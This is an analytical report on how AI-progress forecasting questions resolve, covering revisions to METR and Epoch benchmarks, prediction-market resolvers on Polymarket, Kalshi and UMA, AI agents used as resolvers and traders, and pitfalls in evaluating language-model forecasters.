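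In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI's later analysis lists it as Yes. Under the old definition, a model was high-risk if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet this standard. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolves as Yes, but no score if it resolves as ambiguous. The Yes fits the danger the question was meant to track, although the question was about a rating on a scale that OpenAI had stopped using.

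Respondents may have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport CBRN risks, as they did with labs and Cybench. Epoch AI doubts this was the main problem, because the same incentive applied to the other categories. It thinks respondents mostly underestimated how much the models could help beginners, which would be a mistake about what AI can do.

A lab's ratings of its own models can still be informative. Under the framework, a high rating meant that OpenAI should add safeguards before release, so the company had some reason to avoid one. A reported high rating is therefore decent evidence of a dangerous ability. The lack of one is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, since the lab may have tested too little or set a demanding threshold.

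### When the scale changes

Testers also revise their own measurements. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original Time Horizon 1.0 method with version 1.1. It updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different testing software. Scores for the same models changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation rather than the software.

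| Model | Horizon under 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon under 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

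Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' horizons under versions 1.0 and 1.1. A graph of the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same number. A slope of 1.206 means that one doubling under version 1.0 becomes about 1.2 doublings under version 1.1, so a model with eight times another's horizon under the old version would have about 12 times its horizon under the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

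A revision like this can change the answer to a question even if no new model is released. Imagine a question on whether METR's page would show a horizon of five hours or more for Claude Opus 4.5. Version 1.0 put the horizon at 4.8 hours, so the answer would have been No. Version 1.1 raised it to 5.3 hours, which would have changed the answer to Yes. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). By October, Metavert found a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's data, so the answer would have been No again.

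Questions about the speed of progress are less sensitive to some of these choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long people take on each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not vary the choice of tasks, and METR's new set of tasks had shortened the recent doubling time by 20%.

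A steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the early models may be relying on progress made where longer tasks were barely harder.

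By early 2026, the test also had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative.

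In May, METR added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put a 96% chance on the horizon exceeding 20 hours this year. METR could settle the question with a figure it considers unreliable, or with a new set of tasks on which 20 hours might mean something different. The traders may well have been right that AI was good enough, but their forecast also depended on METR publishing a number.

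### What the 2026 survey changed

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI helps the people who use it. Manifold created matching markets that reproduce some of the survey's rules, and these rules directly address several of the problems from 2025.

One question is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combined 37 benchmarks when the survey opened, so a lab's decision to skip one test matters less. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the latest official scores count if Epoch AI changes its method. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The resolver may also include a model that came out in 2026 but wasn't tested until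 the following January. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, makes the final decision.

These rules leave fewer gaps, but they give Lifland more to decide. The market also sorts scores into brackets five points wide. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which is in the bracket from 170 to just under 175. Revising that score up by one point would move the outcome to the next bracket without any new model.

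The rules also limit how much an AI's run may cost. In the 2025 survey, Binksmith and colleagues had marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they were unsure what the run had cost. The 2026 rules base the limit on what it would cost to have people solve the problems. Suppose a test has four problems that would cost $10, $20, $50 and $100, and an AI solves half of them. The resolver adds up the cheapest half, which is $30, then adds $20, the highest cost in that half, for each of the two unsolved problems. The AI's run counts only if it cost no more than the total of $70. Labs often don't publish what a run cost, so the resolver may have to estimate it.

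Another question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, is answered by fitting a line to the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months. One trader worked out that if METR published no results after those for Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would be 3.7 months, whatever later models could do.

The same trader noticed that version 1.1 had raised the scores from late 2025 and would therefore make growth in 2026 look slower. If the record reaches 20 hours exactly a year after Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 5.8 months measured from that model's old score of 289 minutes, and 6.3 months measured from its new score of 320 minutes. Those results fall in different brackets of the market. The official calculation uses more than two models, but a change in the early scores affects it in a similar way.

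METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Under the market's rules, a new set of tasks counts only if it is a clear successor to the old one and tasks of the same length are about as difficult as before. If open-ended tasks are harder for AI than well-defined tasks of the same length, Lifland will have to decide whether the new set qualifies.

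The new report also includes tests of skills that earlier benchmarks mostly left out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The survey's RE-Bench question couldn't have revealed this weakness, because RE-Bench problems come with automatic scoring and quick feedback. A forecaster could predict RE-Bench scores perfectly and still be wrong about how well AI can choose what to research.

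FrontierMath scores are now close to the maximum. According to Manifold, the top scores on 21 December 2025 were 40.7% on the first three tiers and 18.8% on the harder Tier 4. By June 2026, traders gave about a 99% chance that both would reach 80% within the year. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A new question about the best Tier 4 score would be almost useless for measuring further progress in mathematics.

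### Missing tests and estimated compute

Forecasters who want to extend trends have few independent measurements. Costa audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and counted 71 substantive measurements, including benchmark results and field experiments. METR's time horizon program supplied 52 of them (73.2%), so a flaw shared by METR's tasks would affect all 52.

The percentage somewhat overstates METR's dominance. Costa's sample has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of METR's measurements, and each system's two horizons come from the same curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly for a planned comparison of computing power with capability, so the sample doesn't represent all AI testing. Even so, much of the public record would stop growing if METR stopped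 publishing.

Outside testers may also see evidence they can't share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but nobody could use what its staff had seen to resolve a question that relies on the underlying figures.

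Sometimes the website a question relies on shuts down. Papers with Code, which listed the best published results on many benchmarks, closed in 2025. If a question named only this site, the resolver would have had to choose another source, and that choice could change the answer because trackers differ in which results they accept.

Estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, are scarcer still for the leading models. Costa found none for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including every closed system from 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both figures, which is very little data for predicting capability from compute.

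Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

This matters when a question resolves based on an outside estimate. One option in Manifold's 2026 market is whether Epoch AI will estimate that some training run has used more than 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Manifold relies on Epoch AI's data or another of its official announcements, so the resolution depends on the estimate even if the true number is different.

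An outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the training run achieves, and the length of the run. Suppose a lab uses a million chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of full speed. An estimator who assumes training took 90 days gets 6.2 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a Yes. If training actually took 60 days, the lab used 4.1 × 10²⁷ operations, too few for a Yes.

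A trader in this market therefore has to predict Epoch AI's assumptions as well as the labs' spending. Kaplan's statement covers only Claude models, and other labs may train on a much larger scale. But if Epoch AI responds with more cautious estimates, the chance of a Yes will fall even if no lab changes its plans.

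## Resolvers: how rulings are made and predicted

After a lab publishes a result, a resolver still has to decide whether it meets the question's rules. The answer is usually obvious, but when it isn't, a forecaster can know exactly what happened and still get the question wrong by misjudging how the resolver will rule.

### Who rules, and who can overrule them

Manifold leaves rulings to each question's author and Metaculus leaves them to its staff, while Polymarket and Kalshi have more elaborate procedures.

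The US and international versions of Polymarket have different resolvers, according to *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026). On the US version, a staff group called the Markets Team decides outcomes. On the international version, anyone who posts a $750 bond can propose an outcome. A first dispute cancels the proposal and leads to a new one. A second dispute sends the question to holders of the UMA token, who vote over 48 to 96 hours. They commit to their votes in secret and reveal them afterwards, and those who stake more tokens have more influence.

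About 98.5% of markets never reach a vote. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Polymarket and UMA records and found that more than half of the disputes arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. A forecaster who sees a contract in dispute should check for this before concluding that its wording is unclear.

The bond discourages small traders from disputing. Suppose a trader would gain $300 if a dispute succeeds and lose the $750 bond if it fails. Leaving aside any reward for a successful dispute, disputing is profitable on average only if the chance of success is above 750/1,050, or 71%. Someone with a larger position on the same side may dispute instead, so the bond matters most in small markets.

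UMA voters can lose part of their stake if they vote against the majority. Each voter is supposed to report the truth because they expect the others to do the same. But when the truth is unclear, a voter does best by guessing how the others will vote. Polymarket's staff can make that guess easy by publishing a clarification of the rules. According to an analysis cited by Shepstone, UMA voters have never overturned a clarification. Polymarket's staff can therefore largely decide an unclear case on the international version too, if they publish a clarification.

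Kalshi's staff decide how markets resolve. Kalshi says this takes from one hour to more than twelve hours after a market closes, depending mostly on when the source's data arrive. Kalshi's filed contract terms also let it start an outcome review before settlement "at its sole discretion". Traders can ask for a settlement but can't force a review.

Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook requires binding arbitration for claims against the exchange, although Shepstone writes that Kalshi has no formal arbitration. These claims would be hard to win because the rulebook makes the exchange liable only if an arbitrator finds gross negligence, recklessness or fraud. An honest misreading of a contract probably wouldn't be enough, so a forecaster can usually treat Kalshi's ruling as final.

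### Adding up the possible rulings

To include the resolver in a forecast, one can list the ways the world might turn out, estimate the probability of each, and estimate how likely the resolver is to rule Yes in each:

P(Yes) = Σ P(state) × P(Yes ruling | state)

Suppose a question asks whether an AI will make a "major" mathematical discovery this year. A forecaster assigns a 20% chance to a result that everyone would call major, 30% to a borderline result, and 50% to no result that would count. The resolver will rule correctly in the clear cases. The table compares a strict resolver, who has a 20% chance of accepting a borderline result, with a lenient one, who has a 70% chance.

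| State of the world | Probability | Contribution with the strict resolver | Contribution with the lenient resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly yes | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Borderline | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Clearly no | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Forecast | | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Replacing the strict resolver with the lenient one raises the forecast by 15 points, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. To have the same effect under the strict resolver, news about AI might have to raise the chance of a clear success from 20% to 35% and lower the chance of a clear failure by the same amount. A reader who sees only the price go from 26 to 41 cents can't tell whether the resolver changed or there was news about AI.

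A clarification can move the forecast even faster. If the strict resolver announces that borderline results will count, the forecast rises from 0.26 to 0.50, and if the resolver rules them out, it falls to 0.20. The original forecast is the average of these two, weighted by the 0.2 probability that the resolver will count borderline results (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.26).

The chances of 20% and 70% could come from a resolver's past rulings. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No to the record. If a resolver ruled Yes in 1 of 8 similar cases, the estimated chance of another Yes is (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 20%. If the resolver ruled Yes in 6 of 8, it is 70%. But few resolvers have faced eight borderline cases that are really alike, so forecasters have to look for other clues.

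### Clues about a resolver

How literally a resolver reads the rules helps predict its rulings. In January 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi ruled No, as PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* recounts. Kalshi also had a market on whether Linda Yaccarino would leave as chief executive of the social network X. She left, but the market stayed open because the full rules also required a replacement, according to *Why Is Kalshi Saying A School District Is The Source*. A trader who had read only the title would have expected an immediate payout.

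Polymarket has sometimes ruled the other way, against the literal wording. In one case, traders bet on whether Donald Trump would say "China" at a cryptocurrency summit. He mentioned China, but Polymarket issued a clarification afterwards that the remark didn't count, and the market resolved No. A resolver's comments are more useful before the event, when traders can still act on them. On Manifold, where a question's author also resolves it, the author's answer in the comments may be the best available evidence of how a borderline case will resolve.

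Forecasters also have to judge whether a resolver will reverse a mistake. In January 2026, Kalshi incorrectly graded several markets on American football teams' season wins. It first refunded the affected traders' stakes without paying their winnings. After a complaint on social media drew more than a million views, it paid the full $1 per contract, as *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes. Shepstone lists an earlier market on the Oscars' television audience where traders complained of a wrong ruling and Kalshi didn't change it. The football error was easy to demonstrate, since the San Francisco 49ers had won 12 games and the contract required more than 10.5. A public outcry would probably help less with a subtler complaint.

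The last clue is what happens when evidence is missing or inconclusive. Suppose Metaculus annulled every borderline result in the example above. Only the clear cases would then count, so the best forecast would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, whatever the forecaster thought of the borderline results.

Kalshi can settle an unresolvable market at its last traded price. It did this after the 2026 Super Bowl, when the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the halftime show and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi, where traders had bet $47.3 million on the halftime markets, couldn't decide whether this was a performance. Polymarket ruled that it was and paid the Yes side in full.

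Kalshi paid 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No contract, regardless of the purchase price, as Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* explains. Someone who had bought Yes at 60 cents lost 34 cents, and someone who had bought it at 10 cents gained 16. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to describe Kalshi's solution as essentially refunds.

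If traders expect this treatment for every borderline case, a fair price *p* in the example satisfies *p* = 0.2 + 0.3*p*, which again gives 0.29. Once everyone knows that the case is borderline, the equation becomes *p* = *p*, so any price is fair if it is also the final price. Traders then need to predict only where other traders will leave the price, not the event or a ruling.

Kalshi used a similar rule for a contract on Iran's leader, settling it at the last price before the leader's death. The contract had drawn about $21.7 million in trades before Kalshi halted it on 28 February 2026. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that on 2 March Kalshi proposed adding such a rule to its general rulebook. A trader who had correctly predicted the leader's departure could therefore have lost money because the leader left by dying.

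### Two gold-medal scores, two sets of graders

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the meaning of an AI result depended on the resolver. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and a gold medal that year required 35 of the 42 points. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five problems and scored 35. OpenAI had asked three former medalists to grade the proofs. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini, but the competition's own graders had marked that model's work.

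The choice of graders mattered because both models scored exactly the minimum for gold. Suppose official graders had a 97% chance of giving full marks to each of the five proofs that OpenAI's panel accepted, independently of the others. The chance of full marks on all five would be 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%, leaving a 14% chance of missing gold, even though the two sets of graders would almost always agree on any one proof.

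The table shows how a question about this achievement would have resolved under five possible wordings. Each wording covers any company's AI unless it names a company.

| What the question requires | After OpenAI's announcement | After Google DeepMind's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A gold-level score, credibly graded | Up to the resolver | Yes |
| A gold-level score from the official graders | Not yet | Yes |
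| A gold-level score for OpenAI from the official graders | Not yet | Not yet |
| Gold-level proofs in a formal language that software can check | Not yet | Not yet |
| An actual gold medal | No | No, since only students can win one |

The last wording sounds the most natural, but a literal resolver would have to answer No however good the AI was. A resolver who followed the author's intent would presumably accept a gold-level score, so a trader had to know which kind of resolver the question had.

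The second wording shows how a ruling can briefly dominate the forecast. Suppose that on 20 July a forecaster was certain that OpenAI's proofs deserved full marks. The forecaster gave a 50% chance that official graders would confirm some company's gold-level score before the deadline, and a 30% chance that, if they didn't, the resolver would accept OpenAI's panel as good enough. The forecast would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. It would rise to almost 1 the next day, although the forecaster had been sure all along that an AI could do it.

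A less confident forecaster would have learned more, because OpenAI had an interest in a good result and had chosen its own panel, which gave some reason to wait for the official graders. Google DeepMind's announcement also showed that a second company had reached the same level. Requiring official grading therefore protected the question from being resolved on an inflated claim, but for a few days the price was partly a forecast about grading formalities.

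### The rescue in Iran

Polymarket traders misjudged a ruling in April 2026, when the contract on US forces entering Iran resolved Yes after its price had fallen almost to zero. Nechepurenko cites this as a dispute over rules rather than facts, since most traders knew that a fighter jet's crew had been rescued.

Once the rescue was public, only one term of the sum was left, and the price was the probability that traders gave to a Yes ruling. Suppose it was 2 cents. A forecaster who agreed with that price would have received a Brier score of 0.98² = 0.96 after a Yes ruling, nearly the worst possible. A trader who thought a Yes ruling had even a 20% chance could have paid 2 cents for a contract they expected to be worth 20 cents on average.

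An earlier ruling may have misled some of them. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Polymarket ruled No on a contract about whether the United States would invade the country, because the contract required an operation intended to establish control over territory. That precedent didn't apply to a contract about entry, since soldiers can enter a country without intending to control any of it, but a trader could have concluded from it that Polymarket doesn't count brief raids.

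This one case doesn't show that traders generally predict rulings badly, since one in 50 contracts priced at 2 cents should pay out even if prices are accurate. To test how well traders predict rulings, a researcher would need to compare prices with outcomes in many cases, using prices from when the facts were public and only the ruling remained uncertain.

### Strict rules or trusted judges

A question writer who wants forecasters to think about AI instead of the resolver can write stricter rules. In the worked example, borderline results have a 30% probability, so the resolver's attitude can move the forecast by up to 30 points. Stricter rules that reduce that probability to 5% would limit the effect to 5 points.

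But strict rules can misclassify an event. For example, a question might ask whether Democrats will pass H.R. 2280, a US bill against buying guns on behalf of other people, with 51 votes in the Senate. Anyone can settle it by looking up the vote, but it would resolve No if Congress passed the same measures in a different bill, which is presumably not what its author meant. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" would fix this, but the resolver would then have to decide whether the other bill was similar enough.

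A reasonable compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and the author's intent when it isn't. This works well among a few people who think alike. In a larger group, people will disagree about whether a sentence is clear, and therefore about when the resolver may consult the intent.

Parallel, the company whose guide warned about trivial pathways, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to rule on AI questions that plain criteria handle badly. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask for a ruling.

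In one of Parallel's examples, someone in 2000 forecasts that by 2020 an AI will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The technology probably existed by 2020, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered harder games this way. But nobody had built the Othello version, so a strict resolver would have ruled No. The council could instead judge whether experts would be more than 95% confident of success if somebody had tried with the technology of 2020 and a given budget. Forecasters would then not need to guess whether anyone would try.

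The council could also compare results on different benchmarks, for example if researchers moved from one version of a game to another. It could decide what terms such as "hard-coded knowledge" mean. Parallel also considered asking how plausible a research plan would seem to a particular evaluator in three years, without defining any event.

Parallel set the condition that judges in such evaluations should be people whose opinions are harder to forecast, and take more resources to forecast, than the underlying event. Otherwise, forecasters will study the judges instead of the event. It also called for the evaluation to track something important that is hard to define in other ways.

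The Othello question probably meets this condition. Most experts would agree about what AlphaZero's method could do, so learning who is on the council would help little. It is less clear that the research plan meets it. An evaluator may have written about the plan for years, and reading those posts could take an afternoon, while assessing the plan could take months.

Parallel kept a database of the council's verdicts. A public record helps judges stay consistent, but it also makes them easier to study. Parallel suggested that it could choose voters at random for each case, which would help. Suppose half of the members accept borderline results 20% of the time and the others 70%. If forecasters know which member will judge the earlier example, they should answer 0.26 or 0.41. If the member is drawn at random after forecasting closes, everyone should answer 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.335. Knowing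 individual members' views then brings no advantage, although knowing the group's average still does.

### Making a false ruling unprofitable

A ruling may be wrong because a trusted judge made a mistake or because an untrusted one was corrupt. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but somebody proposed resolving the contract to Yes, and when somebody else challenged the proposal, a vote by token holders upheld it. Shepstone reports that one large holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Polymarket called the situation unprecedented and gave no refunds.

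The holder didn't have a majority, so other voters must have supported Yes too. Some may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority.

Liu and colleagues explain how someone could profit from such a vote. When the true outcome is clear, contracts on the false outcome trade near zero. An attacker could buy a million of them at 2 cents each, for $20,000, and receive $1 million if voters chose the false outcome.

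Shepstone estimates that buying 51% of all UMA tokens would cost about $22 million, compared with roughly $330 million held on Polymarket. This comparison is only a rough guide to the risk. Buying so many tokens would push up their price, but an attacker needs only a majority of the tokens that vote. The attacker also couldn't win the whole $330 million, because it is spread over many markets.

Liu and colleagues propose a system that sets the required stake separately for each disputed market. Voters commit money they can lose, and the amount needed to control the vote must at least equal what an attacker could gain. If the potential gain is $1 million and control takes half of the stake, voters must commit at least $2 million in total. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who supported the wrong outcome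 lose their stakes, and the money compensates the traders they harmed.

Checking evidence takes time, so the system also has to pay voters enough to take part. Liu and colleagues used past data from Polymarket and UMA to simulate how large this reward must be. For 99% of the markets that attracted enough stake, it was at most about $20 if checking was cheap, $120 under baseline assumptions, and less than $500 if checking was expensive. These sums are small for a market with millions of dollars in trades.

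Their proof that manipulation is unprofitable covers markets with a well-defined outcome. It would apply to the mineral deal, where the public evidence was clear. It helps much less when honest people disagree about whether an AI's proof was "independent". The reviewer's reading of that word then determines who loses their stake, so voters would have a strong reason to predict that reading.

### AI systems as resolvers

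Kalshi already uses an AI agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to check its rulings. Cofounder Luana Lopes Lara described the process in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, relayed in The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. One employee enters a market's outcome, a second adds an independent answer, and Harrison checks whether both match its own answer. Complicated cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get an extra review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Harrison also looks for ambiguous wording in draft contracts, which may prevent some disputes.

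This check can miss mistakes because the three answers aren't independent. The employees and Harrison read the same rules and often the same news reports, so they could all be misled by the same sentence. If the answers were independent, and each employee were wrong 2% of the time and Harrison 5%, all three would be wrong in only 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 50,000. The check is also weaker if employees see Harrison's answer before they enter their own.

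In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI can resolve questions without people. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion.

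An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system should have annulled the question because the named source had no usable data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

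The result probably overstates how well the system would handle disputed AI questions. Before the test, other agents had kept only questions they rated as unambiguous and almost certain to be resolvable by an AI. Few of the disputes described above would have passed that filter.

A forecaster can also learn how particular AI resolvers tend to rule. The three Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. All five annulments came from Claude. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. A forecaster who expects the named source to disappear should therefore plan for an annulment on Metaculus, but for a Yes or No from a resolver like Gemini.

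Adding more copies of the same model helps less than one might hope. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on at least 100. The first two seem to have shared some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Even rare resolver errors matter when forecasting rulings on very unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI breakthrough a 1% chance, and the resolver rules incorrectly 2% of the time, whether or not the breakthrough happens. The chance of a Yes ruling is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. About two-thirds of that comes from cases where the resolver rules Yes but the breakthrough didn't happen.

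## What a track record on these questions shows about a forecaster

People often use past forecasts to decide whose views on AI to trust. Good scores can come from knowing how questions resolve or from understanding AI, so it helps to look at how a forecaster earned them.

### Two trades that turned on a date

The Kalshi trial by Gu and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence that knowing the mechanism helps. They gave $200 to an AI agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and let it trade for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent estimated probabilities for contracts closing in the next 2 to 14 days and compared them with Kalshi's prices. It traded in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%.

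One trade they describe was on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The reserve had held 415.44 million for several weeks, but on 11 March the Department of Energy announced an emergency release of 172 million barrels. Traders expected the level to fall below 415 million. The agent at first agreed, gave Yes about a 13% chance and bought No.

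On 30 March, the agent reversed its position. The official weekly report counts the oil in the reserve as of 7 a.m. on Friday. The department had awarded the first contracts, for 45.2 million barrels, only on Friday 27 March, so the next report would still count any oil that left later that day. The agent sold its No contracts and bought 81 Yes contracts at 12 cents each. The next day, the report still showed 415.44 million barrels and the price rose to 87 cents. The agent sold the Yes contracts for a profit of $60.75, or $45.65 after counting its other trades in the same market.

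Gu and colleagues attribute the profit to the measurement cutoff, not to a different view of the release. If just 1% of the first 45.2 million barrels had left before the cutoff, the level would have dropped below 415 million. The jump from 12 to 87 cents was not news about US oil policy.

Another contract was on whether the president would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April. Many news stories covered an order on treatments for serious mental illness, and the agent's first eight forecasts roughly matched the market's 77%. On 22 April, the agent found that the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count. It cut its forecast to 31% and bought No at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23. Finding the signing date explains only part of this success, because the agent still had to estimate the chance of a new order in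 the remaining three days.

Two selected trades can't show how many of the 129 markets depended on such details, and neither trade was about AI. The petroleum trade was in late March, so it may belong to a run before the 26-day trial. The agent also skipped markets with vague rules and markets on whether somebody would say a certain word. The trial is therefore weak evidence about predicting a resolver's rulings.

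Gu and colleagues also describe successes that had little to do with rules. In a simulated bet, Gemini 3 compared the rainfall so far with the forecast for a coming storm and gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. Kalshi's price for Yes was 98 cents. A No contract cost 5 cents and paid $1 because the total did not exceed two inches.

A forecaster can also profit while being less accurate than the market. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, the price is 50 cents, and a forecaster believes the chance is 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the market's 0.25, but the forecaster pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average. In the live trial, Gu and colleagues attribute about 72 of the 80 percentage points of return to accuracy. Without the three best and three worst trades, however, the return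 was 24%.

### Good scores from leaky tests

Researchers often test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, asking the model to forecast as if from an earlier date, so that they don't have to wait months for answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a model can score well on such a test without forecasting well.

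Sometimes a question's presence in a test reveals its answer. If a test contains only resolved questions and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be Yes, because the question could not resolve No before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one dataset and at least 10% of another. Questions about AI milestones are especially prone to it. A question on whether AI will prove some theorem by 2040 can enter such a test before 2040 only if AI has already proved it. This leaks information, since nobody forecasting a live question knows that it will resolve early.

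Another research team had used a language model to write questions from news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so strangely specific questions tended to resolve Yes. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing, and up to 80% of those with four options.

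This resembles forecasting the mechanism, because the small model used clues about how the questions were created instead of knowledge about the events. But people who write live questions don't know the outcomes, so most of the advantage disappears. Accuracy was only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions. The remaining advantage may come from question writers' habits, which a live forecaster could also fairly use.

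A model can also copy people's forecasts. Manifold's traders had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model could have seen their price in its training data or found it in a web search. Copying also works on live questions and requires no understanding of the rules or AI. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd.

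AI forecasters have recently begun to pass that test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models seemed to beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did significantly worse than experts. A year later, Gu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly but significantly more accurate than the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket.

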